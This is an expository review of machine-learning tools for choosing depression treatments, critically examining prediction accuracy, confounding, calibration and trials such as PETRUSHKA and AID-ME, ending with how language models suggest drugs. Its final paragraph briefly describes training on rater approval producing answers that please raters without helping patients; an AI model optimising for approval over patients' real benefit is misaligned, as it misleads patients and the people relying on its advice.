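A model can predict well who will recover and still not help choose a drug. Suppose it gives the teacher a 60% chance of remission on drug A and 58% on drug B, and gives a retired man 25% and 23%. The 35-point difference between the two people reflects their prognoses. Only the 2-point difference between the drugs bears on the choice, and it is the same for both patients. That difference would be very hard to confirm, because a trial would need about 9,500 patients on each drug for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 58%.

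Developers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who reached remission a higher predicted chance of remission than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC compares different patients, a model can raise it by separating good prognoses from poor ones, without predicting which drug works better for each patient. Suppose half of all patients have a 60% chance of remission and the other half 25%, whichever drug they take. A model that correctly sorted patients into these halves, using no information about drugs, would have an AUC of 0.68.

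*Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies that compared drugs or drug classes, and found that most developers had not separated general prognosis from response to a particular drug. One way to separate them is to test a model on patients who took a different drug. In one of the studies, models for escitalopram and nortriptyline had an AUC of 0.77 on their own drug and 0.57 to 0.62 on the other, so they had learned something specific to each drug. In another, a model trained on sertraline patients predicted response to escitalopram better than chance. The two drugs are closely related, so this could reflect shared pharmacology or general prognosis.

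### Trials and health records

Randomly assigning patients to drug A or drug B makes the two groups about equally ill on average, so a large difference in remission probably comes from the drugs. It still doesn't show how any one patient would have done on the other drug.

In ordinary care, the reasons doctors prescribe one drug over another may also affect recovery, a problem called confounding. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and 60% of mildly ill patients and 30% of severely ill patients remit on either. If doctors give drug A to 80 mild and 20 severe cases, and drug B to 20 mild and 80 severe cases, the remission rates will be 54% and 36%. A model trained on these records would wrongly give drug A an 18-point advantage. Developers can correct for this by comparing patients of similar severity, but only if the records include severity. Records seldom include a doctor's hunch that a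 patient was about to give up on treatment, which can also influence the choice of drug.

*Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* (2025) describes models for 15 antidepressants that draw on a wide range of information from patients' medical records, including 700 diagnoses and 550 current medications. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, but the amitriptyline model, with an AUC of 0.78, identified only 21% of the patients who responded. Patients whose clinicians had prescribed in line with the models were 17.5% more likely to respond. Those clinicians may have been more careful or had patients with simpler problems, so this figure isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of following the models.

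Trials assign treatments at random, but they include a narrower range of people than health records do and often last only a few weeks. PETRUSHKA's developers therefore used general practice records to estimate prognosis and randomised trials to estimate the differences between drugs.

### How the Aifred model works

The team behind Aifred, the Canadian system that combines guideline rules with predictions, trained its model only on data from clinical trials. Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction* that health records often lack a clear outcome and reflect prescribers' biases. They considered 57 studies and kept 22, which ran between 1991 and 2016, each lasting 6 to 14 weeks. The studies included 9,042 adults with at least moderate depression, who each took one of eight antidepressants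 or two combinations.

Merging so many trials meant losing most of the detail. One group of studies had 1,415 variables and another had 624, but they shared only 183, and 41 were left after the team dropped those with too much missing data. A selection step kept 25 of these, plus the treatment itself. Most are symptoms, including trouble falling asleep, waking in the night and waking too early. These would capture the teacher's bad nights, but none of the variables covers work, education or earlier treatments.

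The developers trained a small neural network on 80% of the patients to predict remission at the last recorded visit, tuned it on another 10% and tested it on the remaining 875 people. The software runs a new patient's answers through the network ten times, changing only the treatment, to get a probability of remission for each treatment.

The AUC on the test patients was 0.65, the minimum the team had set in advance. This means the model would rate a patient who remitted as more likely to remit than one who didn't about two times in three. When the team counted any probability of 50% or more as a prediction of remission, the model was right for 60% of patients, compared with 57% if it had predicted "no remission" for everyone. It also missed just over half of the patients who remitted.

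None of these figures measures how well the model chooses between drugs, so Benrimoh and colleagues estimated the benefit in two other ways. Their "naive" analysis took each patient's highest predicted chance across the ten treatments. The average was 54%, about ten points above the rate patients actually achieved. But the highest of ten uncertain predictions tends to be too high. The predicted gap between a patient's best and worst drug averaged 10.8 points. If the drugs were equally good and that whole gap were error, the highest prediction would be more than five points too high.

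The second analysis covers patients who happened to receive the treatment the model ranked first for them. Of these patients, 55% reached remission, compared with 43% overall. This analysis is more persuasive because it uses real outcomes, but the patients came from the data used to train and tune the model, so the model's choices are likely to look better than they would in new patients.

Both estimates also depend heavily on escitalopram. The model most often ranked it first, and Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that it is a main driver of the predicted gains. A doctor could get much of that benefit by prescribing escitalopram to everyone. Measuring the value of personalising treatment would require comparing the model's choices with that simple rule, which neither analysis does.

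Escitalopram's lead may also be partly due to differences between the patients in different trials. Random assignment makes groups comparable within a trial, but pooling also compares patients across trials. Everyone in the first step of STAR*D, one of the pooled studies, took citalopram, so that step had no randomised comparison group. If the trials of one drug recruited people who were easier to treat, in ways the 25 variables don't capture, the network's predictions would make that drug look more effective than it is.

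The developers limited the possible harm by offering only common first-line drugs and combinations of them. If the model is wrong, the patient still gets a treatment that a guideline would support. The randomised trial of the system can test whether the predictions help patients.

### Checking a predicted benefit

Researchers can test treatment-effect predictions more directly in new randomised trials by grouping participants by predicted benefit, then comparing treated and untreated people within each group. *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Schefft, Stuke and colleagues, 2026) did this for online therapy programmes, using a model developed on 923 people and tested in three other trials.

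The model used 12 characteristics, and almost all were prognostic. For example, people with long-lasting low-grade depression improved less whether or not they had the therapy. Only starting severity reliably changed the size of the benefit. Each extra point on the PHQ-9 at the start added 0.16 points to the benefit, so someone who started at 20 could expect to gain 1.6 points more from the therapy than someone who started at 10.

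In the three new trials, the model ranked participants roughly in order of how much they benefited from therapy. The quarter with the highest predicted benefit gained 1.2, 2.3 and 4.4 points more than the quarter with the lowest, though only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Even the lowest quarter gained between 1.2 and 8.5 points from treatment, so using the model to decide whom to leave untreated would have made average results worse in every trial.

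Using a model to choose between two drugs is safer, because nobody goes without treatment. But the effects of two active drugs usually differ less than those of therapy and a waiting list, so the model has a smaller difference to detect.

### Models that fail in new trials

A result from one set of patients may not hold in another. The best-known demonstration is *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024), which used five international drug trials in schizophrenia, with outcomes for 1,513 patients, to predict remission after four weeks. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of remitters and the share of non-remitters that a model predicts correctly, which is 0.50 for guessing.

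| How they tested the models | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the same patients used for training | 0.72 |
| On patients held back from the same trial | 0.60 |
| On a different trial | 0.54 |
| On one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 |

Models trained on one trial and tested on patients from another predicted outcomes better than chance in only three of 20 pairings. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may not have collected the right information, or that outcomes may depend on details of how each trial was run.

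A later study, *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025), offers a simpler explanation. Chekroud and colleagues' models had 217 variables to learn from, and many may have been useless. With too many variables and too few patients, a model picks up chance patterns that don't recur. To test this, Hieronymus and colleagues trained models on 33 variables, mostly symptoms, and then added 184 or 104 columns of random numbers. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.53 for one type of model and from 0.58 to 0.54 for another. The lower figures are close to what Chekroud and colleagues had found, but differences between trials could not have caused the drop, because Hieronymus and colleagues had mixed patients from all the trials together.

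Without the random columns, a combination of five models trained on 4,384 patients reached 0.63 on other patients from the same trials and 0.68 on three trials that weren't used in training. Hieronymus and colleagues still call this far from clinically useful. They also warn that the models may rely on the trivial fact that a patient who starts just above the remission cut-off needs only a small drop in score to reach remission.

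Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained models on two groups: 594 Americans with established schizophrenia and 323 people in Europe and Israel in a first episode of psychosis. Models trained on either group predicted remission at three months in the other with balanced accuracy of 64% to 66%. Results depended on the definition of improvement. The models predicted final severity fairly well but percentage change poorly, and predictions of a 25% fall in symptoms did not carry over to the other group. Final severity depends partly on how ill people were at the start, while a treatment choice depends more on how much they improve.

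So the failure in 2024 was not inevitable, but the models that have worked in new settings since then predict only how patients will do, and with modest accuracy. Such models can stay accurate in new settings under the right conditions. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* (2023) reports AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80 when models from each of three Dutch organisations predicted poor outcomes at the others. These predictions could help a service spot people who need more attention, but not choose which treatment to offer them.

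Developers of depression models seldom test them on outside data. Only seven of the 19 studies that He and colleagues reviewed did so. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and the best results came mainly from small studies with brain or genetic data and no outside test. Another review, *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder* (2026), includes a study of 21 patients whose drugs came from three different classes. The largest study in He and colleagues' review used the records of 77,226 people to predict whether they would stay on treatment, and its AUC at outside sites was 0.63 to 0.66. Aifred's AUC was about the same, although for a different outcome. This suggests that more records of the same kind may not improve accuracy much.

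### Predicting functioning

Evidence from psychosis gives only weak support for the idea that functioning is harder to predict than symptoms. Developers who expect it to be harder might leave it out of their models. Mok, Cheng and Chu (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, reviewed 14 studies and could pool AUCs from four of them. The average AUC was 0.70 overall and 0.68 for functional outcomes such as social and work skills, which is in the same range as the symptom models for depression.

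They rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Results varied widely, and accuracy fell in all four studies that tested a model on outside data. In one, the drop was 2.3 percentage points, and in another, balanced accuracy fell from 79% to 59%. One study's predictions of who would return to work or education held up better in new patients than its predictions of quality of life, which is mildly encouraging for someone like the teacher. But most of this work also predicts prognosis rather than treatment effects. A model could estimate that she has a 70% chance of being back in class by summer without identifying which treatment would help her return.

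### Calibration

A patient deciding whether to risk weight gain for a better chance of remission needs percentages she can trust. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of remission, about 40% remit. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave its AUC unchanged but make its percentages badly wrong.

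To measure calibration, researchers group patients with similar predictions, find the gap between predicted and actual rates in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The average gap for the Aifred model was 0.034, or about 3 percentage points. According to He and colleagues, only Aifred's developers reported calibrated probabilities among the 19 studies.

A model that is well calibrated for one group of patients may not be for another. In Coutts and colleagues' data, about 31% of patients with established schizophrenia were in remission at three months, compared with 68% of those in a first episode. The model trained on patients with established schizophrenia still ranked first-episode patients better than chance, but it underestimated their chances of remission, and its average error rose from 16 to 23 points. A clinic whose patients are healthier or sicker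 than those in the original trials would need to check a model's percentages against its own patients' outcomes before showing them to anyone.

Calibration is also limited because developers can compare predictions only with what happened on the drug each patient took. The Aifred model's 3-point average error is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it predicts the difference between two drugs, and errors of that size could easily reverse a predicted 2-point difference.

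### When a model should abstain

Developers can let a model give no answer when its prediction is too uncertain. Geraci (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Clinical Trials*, argues that this matters most with small datasets, which can't include every type of patient. He also points out that labels such as "responder" are unreliable in psychiatry, so a model may learn more from patients whose data clearly fit their label. Geraci, who founded a company that develops such methods, writes about finding subgroups in trials, but the idea also applies to models that recommend treatments.

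A recommender might abstain because a patient is unlike anyone in its data, or because the drugs' predicted effects are too close to tell apart. Suppose it predicts that drug A beats drug B by 2 points for the teacher, with a plausible range from 6 points worse to 10 points better. Ranking A first would suggest more certainty than the prediction supports. The recommender could instead report no clear difference in remission, and she and her doctor could choose by side effects.

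A model that abstains on hard cases will look more accurate, so developers should report how many patients got no answer and who they were. If a model abstains for 10% of patients from well-studied groups and 50% of those from rarely studied ones, it avoids giving bad advice to the second group but leaves half of them without the help that most of the first group gets.

### Unequal accuracy across groups

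The Aifred team excluded people under 18, people with bipolar disorder and people whose depression had a medical cause, and it chose trials to represent outpatients. Its data therefore provide little evidence about how the drugs would work for the excluded groups or for hospital inpatients. Of the people included, 76% were white, 8% were of African descent and 2% were Hispanic.

Benrimoh and colleagues looked for bias by comparing predicted and actual remission rates by age, sex and ethnicity. The model did not underestimate the rate by more than 5 percentage points in any group of reasonable size. This comparison is useful for detecting needless pessimism, but the test set contained only 22 Hispanic patients, and chance alone can easily shift the remission rate in a group that small by 10 percentage points. Even when the average prediction for a group is correct, the predictions for individuals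 or the choice of drug could be poor. Schefft and colleagues could not make this comparison for ethnicity because the trials they used had not recorded ethnicity consistently.

Coutts and colleagues found that accuracy differed between groups of patients. Their model for established schizophrenia had a balanced accuracy of 71% in men and 63% in women, who made up only 27% of the training group. It was 70% for white patients and 67% for others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first-episode group, accuracy ranged from 54% for people on quetiapine to 75% for people on haloperidol. Differences in accuracy between drugs are a particular problem for a recommender, which has to compare predictions for different drugs.

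The outcome measure can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. He and colleagues warn that cultural differences in how people express symptoms may lead models to rely on features that matter only in one region. Suppose people in one community tend to describe depression as tiredness and pain, and play down sadness and worthlessness, so that they score 3 points lower on the PHQ-9 than equally ill people elsewhere. Someone there who should score 7 would score 4, and the data would record a remission. A model trained on those data would overestimate how well treatment works in that community. Comparing predicted with recorded remission would not reveal the error, because both depend on the same questionnaire. Detecting it would require interviewing patients recorded as recovered.

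## Randomised trials of treatment recommenders

Even an accurate model may not help patients, because doctors may ignore it or already be choosing the same drugs. To find out whether a recommender improves care, researchers randomly assign some patients or clinicians to use it and compare their results with those of a group that doesn't. Psychiatry has had few such trials. The two main antidepressant trials tested PETRUSHKA in 540 patients and Aifred's system in 74.

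### PETRUSHKA's results

Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues published the results of the PETRUSHKA trial in March 2026, in *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*. At 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, they randomly assigned 271 adults to choose an antidepressant with their clinician using the tool, and 269 to usual care, in which the clinician chose without it. The average PHQ-9 score at the start was 16.6, so the teacher's score of 16 would have been typical. But the trial excluded people with post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, eating disorders or alcohol problems, and anyone who had taken an antidepressant in the previous four weeks, according to its ISRCTN registry entry.

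| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the first drug by week 8, for any reason | 17% (41 of 241) | 27% (69 of 252) |
| Stopped it by week 8 because of side effects | 9% (22 of 241) | 16% (39 of 252) |
| Average PHQ-9 score at week 24 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Average score on the GAD-7 anxiety scale at week 24 | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The first row is the primary outcome, which the researchers chose in advance as the main test. About one more patient in every ten was still taking the original drug at week 8 with the tool than without it. In the group that used the tool, 28 fewer people stopped, and 17 of that difference came from fewer people stopping because of side effects.

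Patients in the PETRUSHKA group were 38% less likely to stop (relative risk 0.62, plausible range 0.44 to 0.88). In that group 83% continued, compared with 73% in the other group, so they were 14% more likely to continue. The lay summary in the PETRUSHKA trial's *End of Trial Report* (2026) wrongly says they were "around 40% more likely to continue".

The primary analysis left out 30 people from the PETRUSHKA group and 17 from usual care, some of whom had turned out to be ineligible. If all 47 had stopped their drug, the stopping rates would have been 26% with PETRUSHKA and 32% with usual care. If only the 30 from the PETRUSHKA group had stopped, both rates would have been 26%. The second assumption is extreme, and the trial's result probably reflects a real difference in how many people stayed on their first drug.

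Two patients in the PETRUSHKA group had serious adverse events, and the investigators judged that neither the tool nor the drug had caused them. A trial of this size can't rule out rare harms. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 500, a group of 271 would more likely than not contain no cases.

### What staying on a drug shows

In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani argues that two months on a drug is a meaningful sign that the patient tolerates it and that it may be working. But the outcome covered only the first drug, so patients who switched were counted as having stopped. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that 15 patients in the PETRUSHKA group and 27 in usual care had switched by week 8. Fewer switches may mean fewer poor first choices.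 However, this measure also counts it as a failure when a doctor gives good care by spotting a bad reaction in week 2 and changing the drug.

Symptoms at week 8 did not differ clearly between the groups on any scale, even though more of the PETRUSHKA group were still taking their drug. A small effect could easily have gone undetected. If people who stay on an antidepressant score 3 points lower on the PHQ-9 than they would have after stopping, ten more people per hundred staying on it would lower the group's average score by only 0.3 points.

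At week 24, the average PHQ-9 score was 1.9 points lower in the PETRUSHKA group after adjustment. If that group still had ten more people per hundred taking their first drug than the comparison group, each of them would have to be 19 points better off to account for the difference, but the average patient's score could fall by only 16.6 points. So staying on the drug can't be the whole explanation. The tool may have led people to drugs that worked better for them, but missing data or patients' expectations could also have produced the difference.

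Only 129 people in each group gave a PHQ-9 score at week 24, less than half of those randomised. The two groups would have the same average score if the 140 people missing from usual care had averaged 9.2, like those who gave scores, and the 142 missing from the PETRUSHKA group had averaged 11.1. People who leave a trial often do so because they feel worse, so an average of 11.1 is quite possible, but the missing people would have to have done worse in the PETRUSHKA group than in usual care.

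Patients also knew which group they were in. A patient who has watched software pick a drug for her may expect it to work, keep taking it for longer and rate her symptoms as milder. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that assessors who did not know the patients' groups found no significant difference in symptoms at week 8 or week 24. A difference of 1.9 points is also smaller than the 2.6-point drop that American interviewers produced by stressing the word "bothered" in the PHQ-9's instructions. The assessors' ratings were incomplete too, so they don't prove the tool had no effect on symptoms, but they give good reason to doubt that the effect was as large as patients reported.

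Patients also rated their own health on the EuroQol visual scale, a measure of quality of life. The PETRUSHKA group did better at week 24 but not at week 8, the same pattern as for self-rated symptoms.

The researchers had also planned to measure functioning with the Work and Social Adjustment Scale at weeks 4, 8, 12 and 24. Psychiatric Times reports no differences on the remaining secondary measures, which suggests that any effect on work and social life was too small to detect. This trial would give the teacher good grounds to expect the tool to help her find a tablet she could keep taking, but no grounds to expect an earlier return to her classroom.

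### Different drugs, better matching or a better conversation

The two groups mostly took different drugs. In usual care, 52% received sertraline, 15% citalopram and 9% fluoxetine. English guidance recommended these three drugs first (Harrison, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *Study protocol for the antidepressant advisor (ADeSS)*). In the PETRUSHKA group, 29% received mirtazapine, 28% escitalopram and 24% vortioxetine.

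The groups in the trial therefore differed in their mix of drugs as well as in whether treatment was personalised. If mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine are easier to keep taking than sertraline, advising doctors to prescribe them more often might have achieved much of the same result. To measure what matching drugs to patients adds, researchers would need a third group that received the same mix of drugs without using the tool to match them.

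The conversation may also have helped, since being asked about side effects and taking part in the choice could make patients more willing to put up with a dry mouth for a few weeks. Cipriani told HCPLive that the trial can't separate this from the effect of better matching, but that a factorial trial could. Such a trial might assign patients to the discussion of preferences, the personalised ranking, both or neither.

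The researchers are designing their next trial to be double-blind, so that neither patients nor clinicians know who is getting the real tool. Gratzer (2026) reports in his newsletter on psychiatric research that they rejected this design for the first trial as unethical, because a sham tool would have made random recommendations that could harm people. But a sham tool could instead show three drugs that a guideline recommends for anyone, so its users would get ordinary good care.

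### Primary care and psychiatrists

In primary care, 16% of patients who used the tool stopped their drug (36 of 226), compared with 28% in usual care (66 of 234). The researchers found no significant benefit among patients treated by psychiatrists. They suggest that psychiatrists already know a wider range of antidepressants and can tailor treatment themselves. In an editorial published with the trial, the psychiatrist Gregory Simon adds that people who see a specialist may be more motivated to continue whatever they are given.

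Both explanations are plausible, but the difference could be due to chance. Subtracting the primary-care patients from the totals leaves 33 people treated by psychiatrists, of whom 5 of 15 stopped treatment with the tool and 3 of 18 without it. If two of those five had kept taking their tablets, the rates would have been 20% and 17%. There is therefore reasonable evidence for using PETRUSHKA in general practice, but almost none against using it in psychiatric clinics.

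Simon's editorial, *Picking antidepressants—patient preferences beat biomarkers*, describes earlier attempts to personalise depression treatment as "decades of disappointment". Subtypes of depression, genes and scans had not reliably predicted who would respond to which drug. He recommends choosing by expected benefits and side effects instead, because asking patients what they want to avoid is inexpensive and doesn't delay treatment. This is sensible advice, but the title goes further than the evidence, because no group in the trial had a biomarker test, and no group was asked for its preferences without also getting the tool's predictions.

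In an interview with HCPLive (2026), Cipriani said the big challenge is using predictions for people unlike those whose data were used to build the model, and he warned against automatically trusting any such prediction tool.

### Why so much mirtazapine?

PETRUSHKA ranks drugs partly by predicted HAM-D scores, so the scale's insomnia items could have raised mirtazapine's ranking, just as they may have favoured the drug in the company trials. It is unclear whether this happened in PETRUSHKA.

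Other explanations fit the figures equally well. Mirtazapine causes fewer sexual problems than most SSRIs, so it would rank well for patients who wanted to avoid them. Ostinelli and colleagues also list insomnia among the predictors, so the software may have recommended mirtazapine mainly to people who were sleeping badly.

The blinded HAM-D ratings don't show which of these possibilities is correct. If the sleep items made mirtazapine look 2 points better than it was, the 29% of the group who took it would have lowered the group's average by about 0.6 points, which is probably too small a difference to detect in a trial of this size. A better test would be to rerun the rankings for the same patients without the sleep and appetite items and count how often mirtazapine stayed in the top three. Weight gain from mirtazapine also warrants more than eight weeks of follow-up, especially in patients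 who chose not to answer the questions about side effects.

### AID-ME

Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (2025), tested Aifred's system, which combines guideline software with a model that predicts remission with modest accuracy. They randomised 47 clinicians, rather than patients, so that no clinician would treat some people with the software and others without it. The comparison was demanding because clinicians in the control group had the same guideline training and received their patients' questionnaire results as documents, and their patients used the same app.

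Remission meant a MADRS score below 11 at the patient's last assessment, up to 12 weeks after treatment began. Of the 42 patients whose clinicians had the software, 12 reached remission, compared with none of the 19 whose clinicians did not have it. Neither the patients nor the raters who scored them knew which group each patient was in, so expectations are less likely to have biased the results than in PETRUSHKA.

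The missing data are a bigger problem. The analysis left out 13 of the 74 eligible patients because they had no second MADRS score, and 11 of those 13 were in the software group. The least favourable assumption for the software is that all 11 stayed ill and both missing patients in the comparison group recovered.

| Assumption | Software group | Comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, without the missing patients | 12 of 42 (29%) | 0 of 19 (0%) | 29 points |
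| Missing patients counted against the software | 12 of 53 (23%) | 2 of 21 (10%) | 13 points |

If the software made no difference, a gap as large as the published one would arise by chance in only about one trial in 80, and a gap as large as the second in about one in three. The second row is not a best estimate of the truth, but the two rows differ by only two recoveries and eleven absences.

The comparison group also had fewer remissions than expected, either by chance or because its patients were unusual. About 10% of similar patients, with recurrent depression and several other conditions, reach remission. At that rate, a group of 19 would have no remissions about one time in seven. Benrimoh and colleagues make a similar calculation and expect a larger trial would have found a gap in remission rates of about 20 percentage points.

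Even the published odds may be too favourable, because the main statistical test treated the 61 patients as independent, although they shared at most 27 clinicians. If one especially good clinician in the software group had several patients who recovered, those recoveries would reflect her skill more than the software's effect.

Clinicians also knew which group they were in when they recruited patients. Among clinicians who recruited anyone, those with the software enrolled 53 patients, about three each, and those without it enrolled 21, about two each. Enthusiastic clinicians may work harder, or may put forward patients they expect to do well. The patients' records give little support for the second possibility, since patients in the software group had slightly worse depression at the start (33 points against 30 on the MADRS) and fewer of them had jobs.

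Other results also favoured the software but were not conclusive. In the software group, 40% of patients responded and scores fell by an average of 12.0 points, compared with 16% and 4.9 points in the comparison group. The researchers ended the trial early because pandemic delays had used up its money. Stopping for that reason is less likely to exaggerate effects than stopping because the results look good, but it left the trial much smaller than planned. Many of the investigators, including the lead author, were employees or shareholders of Aifred, and they call for a larger trial by independent researchers.

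### How much of the effect was AI?

Clinicians used the AI model far less than the rest of Aifred's system. At the first treatment visit, 67% of them opened its predictions. Only 7% did at the second visit, and almost none did after that, as intended. Between 47% and 80% of clinicians opened the guideline module, which covers the rest of treatment, at each of the five visits.

If there was any benefit, most of it therefore more likely came from the guideline module than from the model. The module could prompt a clinician to raise a dose in week 4 instead of waiting until week 8. The model also tended to recommend escitalopram, which limits how much its recommendations could have added.

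Older trials show that rule-based decision support can help without machine learning. Harrison and colleagues summarise three. In Kurian and colleagues' trial, 41% of patients responded when their doctors used software based on a Texas treatment algorithm, compared with 26% in usual care. In Adli and colleagues' trial, patients reached remission sooner and changed drugs less often. But Rollman and colleagues found no difference in depression after six months. The gap in response rates was larger in AID-ME (about 25 points) than in Kurian's trial (15 points), but AID-ME had only 61 patients, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

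Separating the effects of the guideline rules from those of the predictions would take a trial in which some clinicians use the guideline software alone and others use it with the predictions switched on. If the rules produce most of the benefit, a health service could get most of it from the guideline software alone. Harrison and colleagues designed such software for English general practice and built it into the records system that doctors already use. Their trial was a feasibility study with a target of 86 patients, and they did not intend it to test whether one group did better. Its list of outcomes is unusually good and includes body mass index and the Social and Occupational Functioning Assessment Scale.

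### Gene tests and brain scans

A trial of gene-guided prescribing, published in May 2026, had a similar result to PETRUSHKA. 2 Minute Medicine's *Use of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors guided by pharmacogenetic testing* (2026) reports that after three months, scores on a self-rated depression scale had fallen by 4.3 points with gene tests and 4.0 points without. Side effects were about equally burdensome in both groups. At six months, 48% of patients with gene tests and 39% of those in usual care were in remission. Blake and Hines (2026) describe this as a possible longer-term benefit that future studies should examine.

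Two trials found no early difference in symptoms but a better result at six months, which makes a delayed benefit somewhat more plausible. If a drug causes fewer problems, people might stay on it long enough to recover, so the benefit would appear slowly. However, both late results came after the first comparison of symptoms had found no difference, and researchers who compare several outcomes on several dates will sometimes find a difference by chance.

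In Zhukovsky and colleagues' trial of bupropion and sertraline, using brain scans and other markers to match patients to a drug brought no benefit. UCI Health (2026) gives more prominence to another comparison, in which 71.4% of patients with favourable markers for both drugs responded, against 42.8% of those with no favourable markers. The second group had only seven patients, three of whom responded.

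### Matching patients to psychological treatment

Several years earlier, *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of allocating psychotherapy in England. In stepped care, as Lam and colleagues define it, patients usually start with the least intensive treatment that works for their kind of illness and move up if they need more. In stratified care, they start with a treatment matched to the severity and complexity of their needs. In this study, a prediction algorithm helped decide who should go straight to intensive therapy.

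About 52% of patients in stratified care improved reliably and moved into the healthy range on the PHQ-9, compared with 45% in stepped care. Stratified care also cost more because more people received intensive therapy, so some of the gain may come from the extra treatment. The trial can't show how much the algorithm added by choosing the right people for it. The result still weakens the University of Oxford's claim that PETRUSHKA is the first clinical prediction tool in mental health to prove effective.

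A trial from the same period tested a decision-support system for therapists at an outpatient clinic for cognitive behavioural therapy. It assigned 335 patients and their therapists to the system and 203 to usual treatment. For the first ten sessions, the software recommended focusing on problem-solving, motivation or a mix of the two. Later it warned therapists about patients at risk of a poor result and suggested ways to respond. Patients did better, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, when their therapists followed the recommended strategy. But therapists chose whether to follow it, so this comparison was not randomised. They may have departed from the advice mostly with patients who were already struggling.

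Another approach is to choose the therapist instead of the therapy. *Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy* describes a trial in which Constantino and colleagues used therapists' past results to class them as effective, neutral or ineffective with particular problems. The best match for a patient was a therapist with a record of success in the patient's three worst problem areas. Over up to 16 weeks, matched patients improved more than those assigned a therapist as usual, by speciality, timetable and insurance.

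Therapists did better with their matched patients than with their other patients, which suggests that matching did not simply send people to the best therapists. The differences were 0.75 of a standard deviation on a measure of symptoms and functioning and 0.50 on a measure of general distress, both large for psychotherapy. Neither patients nor therapists knew who had been matched. This is stronger evidence for matching itself than either antidepressant trial provides, but a clinic can only copy the method if it has years of results for each therapist and enough therapists to choose from.

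Newer trials may supply data for more such matching. *A randomized controlled trial of Internet-delivered guided and unguided cognitive behaviour therapy* (Watkins, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) sets out a comparison of online therapy with and without a human guide for British university students. Randomly assigning students to the two versions would let researchers estimate which students need the guide and which do as well without one.

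### What the trials measured

None of these trials used functioning alone as its primary outcome. The therapist-matching trial came closest, but its primary outcome was a total score across 12 areas of symptoms and functioning. A good total can't show whether someone like the teacher slept better or went back to work.

| Trial | Primary outcome | Recommender against comparison | Was functioning measured? |
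|---|---|---|---|
| PETRUSHKA | Stopping the first antidepressant by week 8 | 17% against 27% | Yes, as a secondary outcome, with no reported difference |
| AID-ME | Remission on the MADRS at the last assessment | 29% against 0% | The main article gives no result |
| Stratified care | Reliable improvement and recovery on the PHQ-9 | 52% against 45% | Not in the primary outcome |
| Therapist matching | Combined symptoms and functioning over up to 16 weeks | Better by 0.75 of a standard deviation within therapists | Yes, as part of the total |
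| ADeSS, guideline software | Feasibility, including how many patients drop out | Not designed to compare results | Yes, on a separate scale |

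## Language models that suggest psychiatric treatments

Patients, relatives and clinicians ask general language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about psychiatric treatment. Developers don't usually train these models on patients' outcomes, but the models can often name a sensible antidepressant because they have learned from what doctors and researchers write about treatment.

### From text to a drug name

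A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, explain the process. Training on journals, web pages and books teaches the model to score each possible next token by how well it continues the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

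p(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(sⱼ / T)

Here s is a token's score and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose the teacher has described her symptoms, the reply so far reads "I would suggest", and it can continue only with "sertraline", which has a score of 2, or "escitalopram", which has a score of 1. The model writes "sertraline" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 62% at a temperature of 2. If she asks twice, the model may suggest different drugs. The 73% measures only how well the word fits the text, not her chance of recovering on sertraline.

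The text that language models are trained on includes guidelines and trial reports, so the answer a model finds most likely is often good advice. But Satodiya (2026), in *Generative AI for the Clinical Psychopharmacologist*, warns that a model built to produce likely language can also give a wrong dose or cite a study that doesn't exist, as confidently as it gives good advice.

Developers then train the model on example questions with good answers, and after that on ratings. Raters, who may be people or another language model, score or compare answers, and developers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The proxy outcome is therefore a rater's approval. A rater can tell in a few minutes whether a reply to the teacher is kind, clear and consistent with a guideline, but not whether she will be back in her classroom by summer. By Goodhart's law, heavy training on approval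 may produce answers that please raters without helping patients.

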